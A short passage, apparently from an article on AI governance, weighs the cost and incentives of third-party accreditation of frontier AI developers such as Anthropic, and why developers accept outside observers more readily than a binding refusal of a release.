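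Developers have also begun to give assessors access, which lowers the extra cost of accreditation. If METR's team at Anthropic already had most of the access an accreditor needed, accreditation might add only $50m a year, and 1 percent of revenue would be enough. Hindustan Times reports that Amodei promised not to bend to "business or political pressure", so sending METR away would be embarrassing. But none of these assessors can fail the company against an outside standard, and none is known to have stopped a release. It is much easier for developers to accept observers than to accept an accreditor's refusal.

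The developers' shared reputation may help too. In their lawsuit, the advocacy groups blame several developers together, and Hassabis's plan won cautious praise even from Elon Musk, whose company xAI is the only major American developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group. But if an ordinary failure had moved 5 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue to its competitors, they would have gained about $850m. Developers therefore have good reason to police one another only over accidents that would hurt them all.
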